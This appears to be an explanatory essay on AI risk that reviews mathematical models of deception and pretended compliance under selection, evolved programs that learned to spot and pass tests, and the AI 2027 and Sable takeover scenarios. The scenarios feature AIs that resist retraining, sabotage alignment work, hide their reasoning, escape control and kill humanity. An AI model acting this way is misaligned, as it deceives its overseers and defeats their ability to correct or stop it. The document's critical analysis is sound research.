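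This is a plausible account of where present systems' goals come from, but it doesn't show what selection would do to later systems. Heylighen explains that animals acquired their drives because those without them died out. An AI population under ecosystem conditions might acquire similar tendencies in the same way. Even under breeder conditions, a company may keep whichever system is harder to remove, even if that system has no drive to survive.

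Hendrycks predicts sycophancy too, but draws a gloomier conclusion from it. People can reward an AI system only for what they believe it has done, so a system may be rewarded as much for appearing useful as for being useful. A flattering system is submissive in the sense that it gives users what they ask for. But because their approval helped to shape it, it may also leave out important facts they don't want to hear. Sycophancy is therefore compatible with domestication, but it is also an example of selection favouring a mild form of deception.

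How far this could go depends on how well people can check the work. Suppose one assistant completes 80% of its tasks and admits failing the rest. Another completes only 70% but conceals five out of every six failures, so it appears to succeed 95% of the time. Users will prefer the second assistant unless they uncover more than 60% of the hidden failures. They will usually notice when a program crashes, but a company that follows an AI system's advice on strategy may never find out how much better the alternatives would have been.

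## Mathematical models and computer experiments on evolving AI

Whether an assistant that conceals its failures wins customers depends on how many of those failures people discover. Much of the selection argument depends on quantities like this, most of which Hendrycks leaves unspecified. Anyone who turns the argument into a theorem or a simulation has to specify how faithfully AI systems pass on their traits, who rewards which behaviour, and how long an advantage lasts. The resulting models are useful mainly for finding out which assumptions lead to disaster. They can't forecast what will happen, because nobody has good estimates of these quantities for real AI systems.

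### AI systems that design their successors

Biologists have modelled evolution mathematically for a century, but their models usually assume that mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. An AI system that designed its own successor could change almost everything at once. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore represents the possible AI programs as an endless branching tree. Each program proposes new programs with fixed probabilities, and no branch leads back to an earlier program. Humans can't choose which designs a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power to give its successors, and the model treats that amount as the program's fitness.

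A program's immediate success can be misleading. If a program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, it will soon fall behind a program whose whole line has a fitness of 2. Harris measures long-run success with what he calls the lineage exponent. Let F₀ be the program's own fitness, F₁ the average fitness of its successors, F₂ that of their successors, and so on. The lineage exponent is the value that

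(F₀ × F₁ × … × Fₜ₋₁)^(1/t)

approaches as the number of generations t grows, if it settles down at all.

Because the averages are multiplied together, a generation with low average fitness leaves the lineage smaller in every later generation. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, so a lineage that stays at 2.2 will outgrow it, even though the ordinary average of 1 and 4 is 2.5. After ten generations, the alternating lineage has grown 1,024-fold and the steady one 2,656-fold.

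Average fitness can fall when programs design their successors, even if selection favours the fitter programs. The biologist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that average fitness never falls if there is no mutation, which is the special case of the Price equation in which copying changes nothing. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs exactly one successor, which is half as fit as the program that designed it. Fitness then falls towards zero because humans never have a better design to favour.

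Harris proves that average fitness approaches its highest reachable level under a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which is equally fit and produces only copies of itself. Even a chance of one in a thousand is enough. If a program with a fitness of 2 designs mostly poor successors, its locked copies still double in number every generation and eventually vastly outnumber all less fit programs. A company that kept every past model available for copying would come close to meeting this condition.

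The proof also requires an upper limit on fitness. Without one, each new record-holder could produce so many defective successors that they outnumbered all the older locked copies. A large share of the population could then be useless at any given time, however high the average fitness was.

Even a population close to maximum fitness may not be safe. Harris shows that people can expect the benefits of maximum fitness only if the harm a program can do has a limit. Without such a limit, a single bad program could cause a catastrophe even if almost all the others were excellent.

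### Rewards for appearing useful

Harris also considers what happens when humans partly reward the wrong thing. He divides a program's fitness into two contributions:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception.

The second contribution is the extra computing power a program gains by misleading the people who evaluate it. Harris assumes that the two features evolve independently, so deceptive programs are neither better nor worse than honest ones at designing capable successors. Assuming η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, he proves that both contributions approach their highest reachable levels, because their sum can't reach its maximum unless each does.

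Suppose that modest capability contributes 1 to a program's fitness, high capability contributes 1.3, and deception adds 0.2. The four possible kinds of program start with equal shares of the population and reproduce only by copying themselves. After t generations, each kind's share is proportional to its fitness raised to the power t.

| Kind of program | Fitness | Share at start | Share after 10 generations | Share after 20 generations |
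|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest capability, honest | 1.0 | 25% | 1.3% | Under 0.1% |
| Modest capability, deceptive | 1.2 | 25% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| High capability, honest | 1.3 | 25% | 17.5% | 5.3% |
| High capability, deceptive | 1.5 | 25% | 73.3% | 93.5% |

Deceptive programs grow from half the population to about 95%, even though capability affects fitness more than deception does. But this result depends on capability and deception being independent. Suppose no program could be both highly capable and deceptive, perhaps because deception took effort away from the work. Honest, highly capable programs would then make up 83% of the population after 20 generations, and their share would keep growing.

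The model also gives each program a fixed fitness, so a deception that works once always works, whereas real evaluators can learn from being fooled. Harris acknowledges that he leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour and the reuse of parts from different designs. His result shows how deception could spread if it is rewarded, but not how large those rewards are in practice.

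Harris suggests basing fitness on automated tests rather than human judgement, so that programs gain nothing by deceiving people. In the small example, this would stop deceptive programs from spreading, but they would remain half the population because nothing would select against them. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, and older experiments suggest this is a serious problem.

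### Evolved programs that passed the wrong test

For decades, researchers have evolved computer programs by copying them with random changes and keeping those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of experiments that went in unexpected directions. In one, an evolutionary system was supposed to repair faulty software for sorting numbers, and an automated test checked whether the output was in order. The evolved software always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contained nothing out of order. In another, the computer scientist Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk by rewarding them for their average speed over the ground. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over.

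An experiment by Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, comes closer to what Hendrycks fears. Ofria studied small programs that copied themselves, and here he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while but then began to rise. The programs had evolved to recognise the test by its inputs and to stop copying themselves during the test.

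Ofria then made the inputs in the test resemble those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising, because some programs now only sometimes did the things that sped up copying. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by monitoring the programs in their normal environment and deleting any that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

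This bears on Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI system would already have to be selfish to fake docility. Ofria's programs had no goals and no understanding of what a test was, yet mutation and selection produced the same outward behaviour. His experience also supports their view that people can notice and correct such problems. But Ofria could easily measure copying rates outside the test, while AI developers may have no such independent measure of deception or willingness to cause harm.

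Conditions also affected whether evolved behaviour was honest. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that had to find food while avoiding poison, and could signal with a blue light. Under conditions meant to favour altruism, the robots evolved to signal where the food was. But in some cases, once robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to signal at the poison. In other experiments that favoured competition, some robots still lit up at the food but parked behind it, where their rivals couldn't see the light.

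These accounts can't be used to estimate how often evolution goes wrong, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being striking. Researchers also usually fixed the problem once they understood it. The programs were far simpler than modern AI systems, and most of them changed by blind mutation over many generations. The accounts are good evidence that a population can come to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, but weak evidence that commercial AI systems will do so.

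### Helping people as insurance

Samuel Butler, who expected machines to take over, also suggested that they might treat us kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when natural selection would favour such kindness. Selection favours helping only if people direct some benefit specifically to the systems that help. Dependence alone isn't enough, because if helpful AI systems make people richer, and richer people build more AI of every kind, the systems that did nothing gain as much as those that helped.

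Lo and Zhao model lineages of AI systems, each made up of many copies that share a design and infrastructure. In each generation, a copy either spends all its resources on replication or gives up a fraction c of them to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call providing the service aligned behaviour and the alternative self-directed behaviour. With probability p in each generation, a failure such as a software fault or power loss hits every copy in the lineage at once. A copy then survives only if someone restores it. If people prefer to restore copies that have helped them, a copy that helps has fewer resources for replication but is more likely to survive a failure.

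Suppose that each generation has a 2% chance of a failure and that helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. Suppose also that people restore every copy that helped and no others, and that AI systems can't restore themselves. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure. One that always helps survives every failure intact but multiplies 10% less in each normal generation. If a fifth of the copies help, the lineage loses 80% of its copies in a failure but multiplies only 2% less in a normal generation. Over 50 generations with one failure, this mixed lineage ends up about 13 times as large as the one that always helps, since 0.2 × (0.98/0.9)^49 ≈ 13.

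A fifth turns out to be the best share in this case. When restoration is the only thing people offer in return, the share that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and 100% if it is above 1. Here s is the accuracy of human targeting. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so they favour neither when s is 50%. The quantity h is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. The formula gives the following results for the same failure rate and cost of helping:

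| Accuracy of human targeting | AI cannot restore itself | Self-restoration at 10% of human capacity | Self-restoration at 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% aligned | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Selection therefore favours some alignment only when people target their help accurately and AI systems have little capacity to restore themselves. If the systems can't restore themselves at all, targeting must be more than 85.5% accurate. If targeting is perfect, alignment disappears once the systems' own capacity reaches about 20% of the human capacity.

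Lo and Zhao describe several ways in which these conditions could break down. A lineage could put resources into restoring itself, and once this protected it more than spending the same resources on helping people, selection would abruptly switch to favoring self-restoration. If the supply of human help were fixed, a growing AI population could also leave less of it for each AI. People might also neglect to check which systems had behaved well, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. In the model, this happens because people who check have fewer descendants, which is an implausible account of how societies manage technology, but people also leave such tasks to others for more ordinary reasons.

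The thresholds also depend on copies acting independently. Copies of one model often behave alike, and if all the copies in a lineage did the same thing at the same time, the lineage couldn't spread its risk across them. Selection would then favour complete alignment or none. With perfect targeting and the same failure rate and cost, alignment would disappear once self-restoration reached about 0.6% of human capacity, rather than 20%.

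A more hopeful possibility is that people reward helpful systems in normal times as well. Lo and Zhao prove that selection favours complete alignment if

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c,

where B is the reward as a fraction of the resources that a copy normally devotes to replication. With perfect targeting, a 10% reward would cover a 10% cost. AI companies already earn money by selling services that customers want, so helping customers often pays for new copies. The case for relying on insurance alone therefore applies best to benefits that nobody pays for, such as avoiding harm to third parties.

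### Alignment that persists but is too weak

Natural selection could favour some help for people and still not favour enough. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow steadily without AI, that aligned actions speed up this growth, and that self-directed actions slow it down. Both effects increase as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If they increase without limit, and the AI population can outgrow people without their help, the human population survives only if the aligned share is above

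harm/(benefit + harm),

where benefit is the good that an aligned action does and harm is the damage that a self-directed one does.

If an aligned action does five times as much good as a self-directed action does harm, the required share is one sixth, or 16.7%. In the table, perfect targeting and self-restoration at 10% of human capacity give an aligned share of only 10.2%, so the human population would eventually fall to zero. With perfect targeting, the aligned share would reach 16.7% only if the AI systems' capacity to restore themselves stayed below about 3.4% of human capacity.

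In this model, AI systems with no ability to restore themselves could not drive humanity to extinction. As the human population shrank, people would be less able to restore AI systems, and each failure would cut the AI population more deeply. The harm from AI would then fall until people could recover.

When AI systems are partly independent and human capacity depends on the size of the human population, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures. In 52% of them, the aligned share rose above the required level within ten human generations, which ensured that people survived. In the successful run they show in detail, five failures in the first human generation held back the AI population while the human population grew, whereas the unsuccessful run had only one failure in that generation.

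They also drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. The aligned share was high enough in 2.4% of cases under their baseline ranges and in 99.7% when they made all the ranges more favourable. They point out that these figures are not probabilities of real outcomes.

The human extinction result also depends on self-directed AI doing net harm to people, and on this harm growing as AI becomes more abundant. Competition for land and energy might have that effect, but the model assumes it rather than deriving it. If self-directed systems were merely useless to people, even a small amount of alignment would be enough to avoid this result.

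### Penalties and pretence

People don't have to rely on rewards, because for now they can refuse to run AI systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that reduces the number of copies a system leaves if evaluators judge it to be self-directed. In their example, even without the penalty, complying reduces the number of copies by 10%, merely appearing to comply by 15%, and replicating outside human control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge compliant and openly self-directed systems 10% of the time.

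Genuine compliance is the most successful response only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Systems do better by openly ignoring people's wishes if the penalty is smaller, and by only appearing to comply if it is larger, because compliant systems then lose too many copies to mistaken penalties. For example, a 90% penalty leaves a compliant system with 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 81.9% of the copies it could otherwise have made, compared with 85% for a system that only appears to comply.

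The upper limit on useful penalties comes from assuming that evaluators never detect pretence. If they caught pretenders 10% of the time, as often as they wrongly penalised compliant systems, compliance would do better than pretence at every level of penalty. Even a modest improvement in evaluation could therefore achieve more than reducing the penalty.

Alignment that depends on penalties may also fade after the penalties end. Suppose that fully aligned systems leave 5% fewer successors than fully self-directed ones in a normal generation, and that people stop distinguishing between the two. After 50 generations, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed systems would fall to about 8% of its original value (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). With a new generation every six months, this would take 25 years.

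### Races between developers

Harris and Lo and Zhao largely treat people's rewards and penalties as given. Hendrycks thinks competition will prevent developers from rewarding safety even if they want to. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) works out when competition would have this effect in a simplified race to build a dominant AI system. Developers can either pay for safety precautions or skip them and work s times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The first to finish wins a large prize, and those who tie share it. In the simulations, 100 virtual developers race in pairs and tend to imitate those who do better.

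In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything that developers earn along the way. Let the prize be worth 1, and suppose that unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% chance of a setback. The model counts gains per unit of time, so working 1.5 times as fast multiplies the gain by 1.5. A developer's expected gain depends on its rival's choice:

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
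|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, each can expect only 0.3, compared with 0.5 if both are safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Hendrycks describes.

However, the dilemma arises only for some levels of risk. Han and colleagues show that developers do better collectively by being safe when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but that imitation leads them to be safe only when it is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, developers race recklessly and would benefit from regulation. Above 78%, the danger to themselves is enough to make them careful. Below 33%, they do better by being unsafe, and regulation would reduce their average gain.

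In a long race, the income from each step matters more than the distant prize. Unsafe developers then become rare if they are likely enough to suffer setbacks or get caught. When they are unlikely to get caught, their most successful opponents start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy makes little difference in a short race, where an early lead can decide the result.

The conclusion about low risks should not reassure anyone about existential risk, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average payoff of the developers in the race. They find the same thresholds for short races when setbacks also affect the other competitors, but they still don't count deaths among bystanders. In their model, a developer that caused human extinction would lose its prize, as it would if it went bankrupt. When people outside the race could also be harmed, even a small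 chance of disaster could justify regulation.

The model also assumes that developers face a known and equal risk, but real developers disagree about the danger. If the true chance of a setback were 90%, well-informed developers would choose to be safe. But a developer that believed the chance was 50% would expect to gain 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 by racing a safe rival, compared with 0.5 by being safe. The developer that most underestimated the risk would therefore be the most likely to race.

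## Narrative scenarios of AI takeover

The developers in Han and colleagues' model choose only between being careful and being fast. Real developers also have to deal with spies, governments and AI systems that may not behave as intended. A narrative scenario includes these and follows events month by month to an ending.

A writer who tells a story about AI takeover has to fill in steps that a general argument can skip. According to the first-principles argument, a misaligned AI would take the resources that people need. But people supply the AI's electricity and chips, so an AI that killed them too early would also destroy itself. The story therefore needs a period in which the AI keeps people alive and cooperative while it arranges to replace them. None of the argument's five premises covers this period, yet it may matter a great deal to anyone hoping to stop the AI.

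Readers can also check whether the parts of a detailed story fit together. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, a standard AI chip of 2024. In the scenario, the company's new datacentres could train a model in 150 days using 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, about 500 times as many as GPT-4 took. Each chip would have to average about 300 trillion operations a second, which is realistic because it is roughly a third of an H100's maximum. Such a check can rule out a story, for example if the chips would have to run at twice their maximum speed, but it can't show that the story is likely.

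A story with dates and figures also makes predictions, so people can compare it with events long before the ending is due.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worked out the events of *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario in a livelier style. The team began with the present, asked what would happen next, and continued one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants, according to the AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo founded.

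Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. He and his colleagues admit that it got many things wrong, but he correctly anticipated training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on AI chip exports. That is an impressive record for one person, though one good forecast isn't enough to tell how much was luck.

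In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when each is unlikely. The team aimed to make the story as plausible as possible at its chosen level of detail. The story's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but by publication none of them had 2027 as their median year for superintelligence.

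### From coding assistants to Agent-4

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 a model called Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, so three months of work takes two.

China's leader responds in mid-2026 by starting to nationalise AI research. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, gets access to almost half of the country's AI computing power. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which makes OpenBrain's lead look fragile and brings the American government closer to the company.

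In March 2027, OpenBrain produces Agent-3, which can do the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. It no longer has to reason in English and can instead pass itself long strings of numbers, which carry far more information than words but are unreadable to people. By September, copies of its successor, Agent-4, make a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, and the human researchers can barely follow what they are doing.

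Agent-4 is misaligned for the reasons Carlsmith gives. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and the appearance of honesty, so it has come to care about making progress in AI research and treats its safety rules as a nuisance. It plans to design the next model to serve Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to its internal workings improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deceiving people, but none of this evidence is conclusive.

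A whistleblower leaks the findings to the press, and the government and OpenBrain set up a joint committee. With DeepCent only about two months behind, the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or restrict it and investigate, and the story divides at this decision.

### The two endings

In the race ending, which the team wrote first, the committee keeps Agent-4 running after quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 is extremely useful and persuasive, and within months officials depend on its advice. The American and Chinese AI systems encourage their governments to build robot factories for military reasons. The two systems then negotiate a peace treaty and jointly design a new AI to enforce it, which secretly serves the AI systems on both sides. For a while most people are rich and comfortable. In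 2030, when the robots no longer need human help and people are in the way, the AI releases biological weapons that spread without symptoms, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside experts, who catch it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down, returns to an older model and trains new ones that reason in readable English. To preserve the American lead, the government gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power. By 2028 the company has a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. The superintelligence makes a deal with China's AI, which is still misaligned, and people become enormously wealthy. However, a handful of people control the most powerful technology in the world. The team does not recommend this course and considers its technical assumptions optimistic.

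The endings differ partly because of one decision and partly because *AI 2027* assumes that alignment succeeds in one of them. We can't learn from a story whether the new training method would work. The scenario is more informative about how an AI could gain power over people without first defeating them. Executives and officials give Agent-5 more authority because it performs well and because they fear what their rivals will do if they hold back.

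### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo's team measures the accuracy of *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story, where 100% means exactly on schedule. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the story's pace. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised this to between 70% and 90%.

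| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading AI company reaches $18 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value in October 2025 |
| The leading American company is three to nine months ahead of the others | The lead was two months at most |
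| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |
| China begins nationalising its AI research in mid-2026 | The team saw no sign of this |

The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. In February, averaging all 15 predictions gave 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The team preferred to average by category, which gave the lower figure. By August they had dropped old forecasts such as the one for SWE-bench, where the actual gain had been less than a fifth of the predicted one. Dropping them may account for part of the improvement.

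The team's forecasts of what comes next have moved even more. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of programming was 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, the AI Futures Project calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the story's pace.

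The outlook changed again when METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the story. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

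This large revision rests on one rough estimate. METR would not be surprised by a true speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the five-month lead could easily turn out to be a delay. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argues that anyone surprised by METR's report should have changed their mind months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration.

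*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) makes a rival, sceptical forecast that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's estimate already puts the second prediction in doubt, but that prediction is hard to grade because "meaningfully" is so vague. *AI 2027* deserves credit for being much easier to grade.

So far, though, the story's track record mostly concerns technology and money. Its main political prediction for 2026, about China, was wrong. The steps that lead to extinction come later, and an accurate revenue forecast provides no evidence about whether Agent-4 would be misaligned or whether a committee would keep using it. If AI research speeds up on schedule, that will show that the danger could come soon, but not that the AI systems doing the research want to take over.

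### The argument over the dates

The strongest criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its dates. Its team published a computer model to support their view that "superhuman coders" could arrive in 2027. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the code and called the model's structure highly questionable.

The model extrapolates METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI completes with a given success rate. The team started from 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave a weight of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then

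4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years. The first twenty doublings, enough to go from 15 minutes to about 130 working years, take 39.5 months, and the infinitely many after that take only 5.5 months. The curve takes the same time to reach infinity from any starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

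Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI research was already progressing 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated the benefit from AI assistants at 3% to 30%. A second version of the model supposedly used results from a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses instead. A widely shared graph of the team's "prediction" did not come from the model.

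Even a better model would have had too little data. Titotal fitted two curves almost equally well to METR's past results. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and they put superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never. The steepest curve put them in mid-2026 and has already proved wrong.

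The team replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They accepted several corrections, paid titotal $500 and traced the problem with past progress largely to a bug. Fixing the bug pushed back the forecast arrival of superhuman coders by nine months. Together, the changes that titotal and another critic prompted moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

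The team kept the accelerating curve. They argue that an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth could never reach. Titotal had objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean completing tasks that take a person infinitely long. The team had also conceded in their original write-up that the horizon might stay finite, because METR's measure requires a fixed success rate and even an excellent AI may fail more often on longer tasks. They also argue that very long tasks depend on the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that has mastered these for year-long projects may need little more for two-year projects. This argument is more persuasive, but it doesn't determine how quickly the doubling times should shorten.

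They also defended publishing an imperfect model. Someone deciding whether to start law school, they argued, has to make some assumption about when AI will transform the job market, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming it won't happen soon. They compared the scenario to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan, which helps an army prepare even though nobody expects the war to follow the script.

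Titotal was right that the model made its dates look far more authoritative than the evidence justified. Even if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, that will not show that the model was sound, because the team's latest forecast relies on evidence that did not exist in 2025. But he examined only the timetable, and the same story could begin in 2035 and end the same way.

### The story of Sable

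Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which has a long-term memory, does not reason in English and becomes much more capable when it runs on more chips at once. Galvanic runs it on a vast number of chips to try to solve famous mathematical problems. During the run, Sable works out that further training would change its goals, and it finds a way to prevent that change without alerting anyone.

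Galvanic then sells access to Sable. Copies of Sable secretly cooperate to get one copy onto computers that Galvanic doesn't control. This copy steals money, hires and manipulates people, and gains access to biological laboratories. At first it avoids building a smarter successor, because it can't be sure that the successor would share its goals. To stop people from building a rival, it releases a virus that causes many kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, people give AI more and more computing power and let robots replace the workers who have died. Sable eventually becomes superintelligent and transforms the planet for its own purposes, which kills everyone who is left.

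Yudkowsky and Soares use this scenario to show that a takeover could proceed through steps readers can understand, not to predict how events will go. They think a real superintelligence would probably use methods that nobody has thought of. They are confident about the ending, though, just as someone who plays chess against the best program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves.

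The comparison with chess explains why the story's details needn't be accurate, but it depends on knowing that one side is much stronger and aims to win. Chess programs are built to win and have beaten people in many games, whereas Sable's strength and hostile goals are premises of the story. Yudkowsky and Soares defend those premises elsewhere in the book, so the story supports their claim that extinction is possible but adds almost nothing to their claim that it is nearly certain.

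The two stories make quite different assumptions:

| Question | *AI 2027* | The story of Sable |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI become so capable? | AI systems speed up AI research over about two years | A new design makes a sudden leap on a huge number of chips |
| Do people notice the danger? | Researchers find worrying evidence and the public hears about it | The company misses it |
| How does the AI gain power? | Governments and companies give it authority | It escapes, steals money and works in secret |
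| Why don't people stop it? | They fear losing a race with China | They don't know what they are facing |
| What would have saved them? | Slowing down and training a safer model | Not building it |

Collier's complaint that the book assumes a sharp break between safe and deadly systems applies fully to Sable. It applies much less to *AI 2027*, in which progress is fast but continuous and people study several weaker models first, so a reader who finds Sable's leap implausible could still worry about Agent-4. Sable gives no clear warnings, so readers who trust governments to act on such warnings should worry about it more than about Agent-4.

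In both stories an AI acquires goals its developers did not intend, hides them and reasons in a form that people can't read. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because both teams drew on the same body of theory, and Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, once did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work.

### Why a vivid story seems more likely than it is

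In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In one experiment, they asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

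The two groups' answers can't both be right, because every future in which both events happen is also one in which relations break down. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it. Scenarios of AI takeover have the same effect on readers. "AI kills everyone by 2030" sounds absurd to many people, while a story of how it happens, in which each event leads naturally to the next, can seem almost inevitable, although it has to be less likely.

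Suppose a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of happening, given the earlier ones. The chance that all 20 happen is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

A story can be unlikely to come true even if each step seems plausible. If it has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 12% chance. With 95% for each step the chance is 36%, and with 80% it is about 1%. *AI 2027* has far more than 20 steps, and many of them, such as the month in which a theft takes place, are much less than 90% likely. The probability that everything in it will happen is practically zero, as its writers would agree.

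### When one story can stand for many

Defenders reply that the probability of one exact sequence doesn't matter, because the story is an example of a large class of similar ones, and the class can be likely even if every member is extremely unlikely. If a doctor describes how a smoker might die of lung cancer at 63 in a particular hospital, and the smoker dies of it at 71 in another, that doesn't prove the doctor wrong.

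Suppose that each of the 20 steps has a 90% chance of happening as described, and that whenever one fails, there is a 90% chance that something else has the same effect. Each effect then has a 99% chance of occurring, and the chance that all 20 occur is 82%, compared with 12% without these alternatives. For example, if China never stole Agent-2, it might catch up through its own research, and the committee would feel much the same pressure.

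But backups help only if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose that 18 of the steps have backups, while every version of the story requires the other two, which each have an even chance. The overall probability is then

0.99¹⁸ × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 21%.

If an outcome depends on a condition that has only a 25% chance of being met, adding backups elsewhere can't raise the outcome's probability above 25%. Stories of AI takeover depend on two such necessary conditions. The AI must have goals for which it would disempower people, and people must fail to stop it in time. There are countless ways to write the theft, the treaty and the virus, but none of them leads to takeover if training reliably produces AI systems without such goals.

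The defence therefore works if, first, changing any detail would leave the ending much the same and, second, there is separate evidence for whatever the different versions have in common. *AI 2027* mostly meets the first condition. Its biological weapons, for instance, hardly matter, since an AI that already controlled the armies and factories could kill people in other ways or ignore them. It does less well at the branch point, where a different vote produces a different ending. For the second condition, the evidence for both stories has to come from arguments about training and from experiments.

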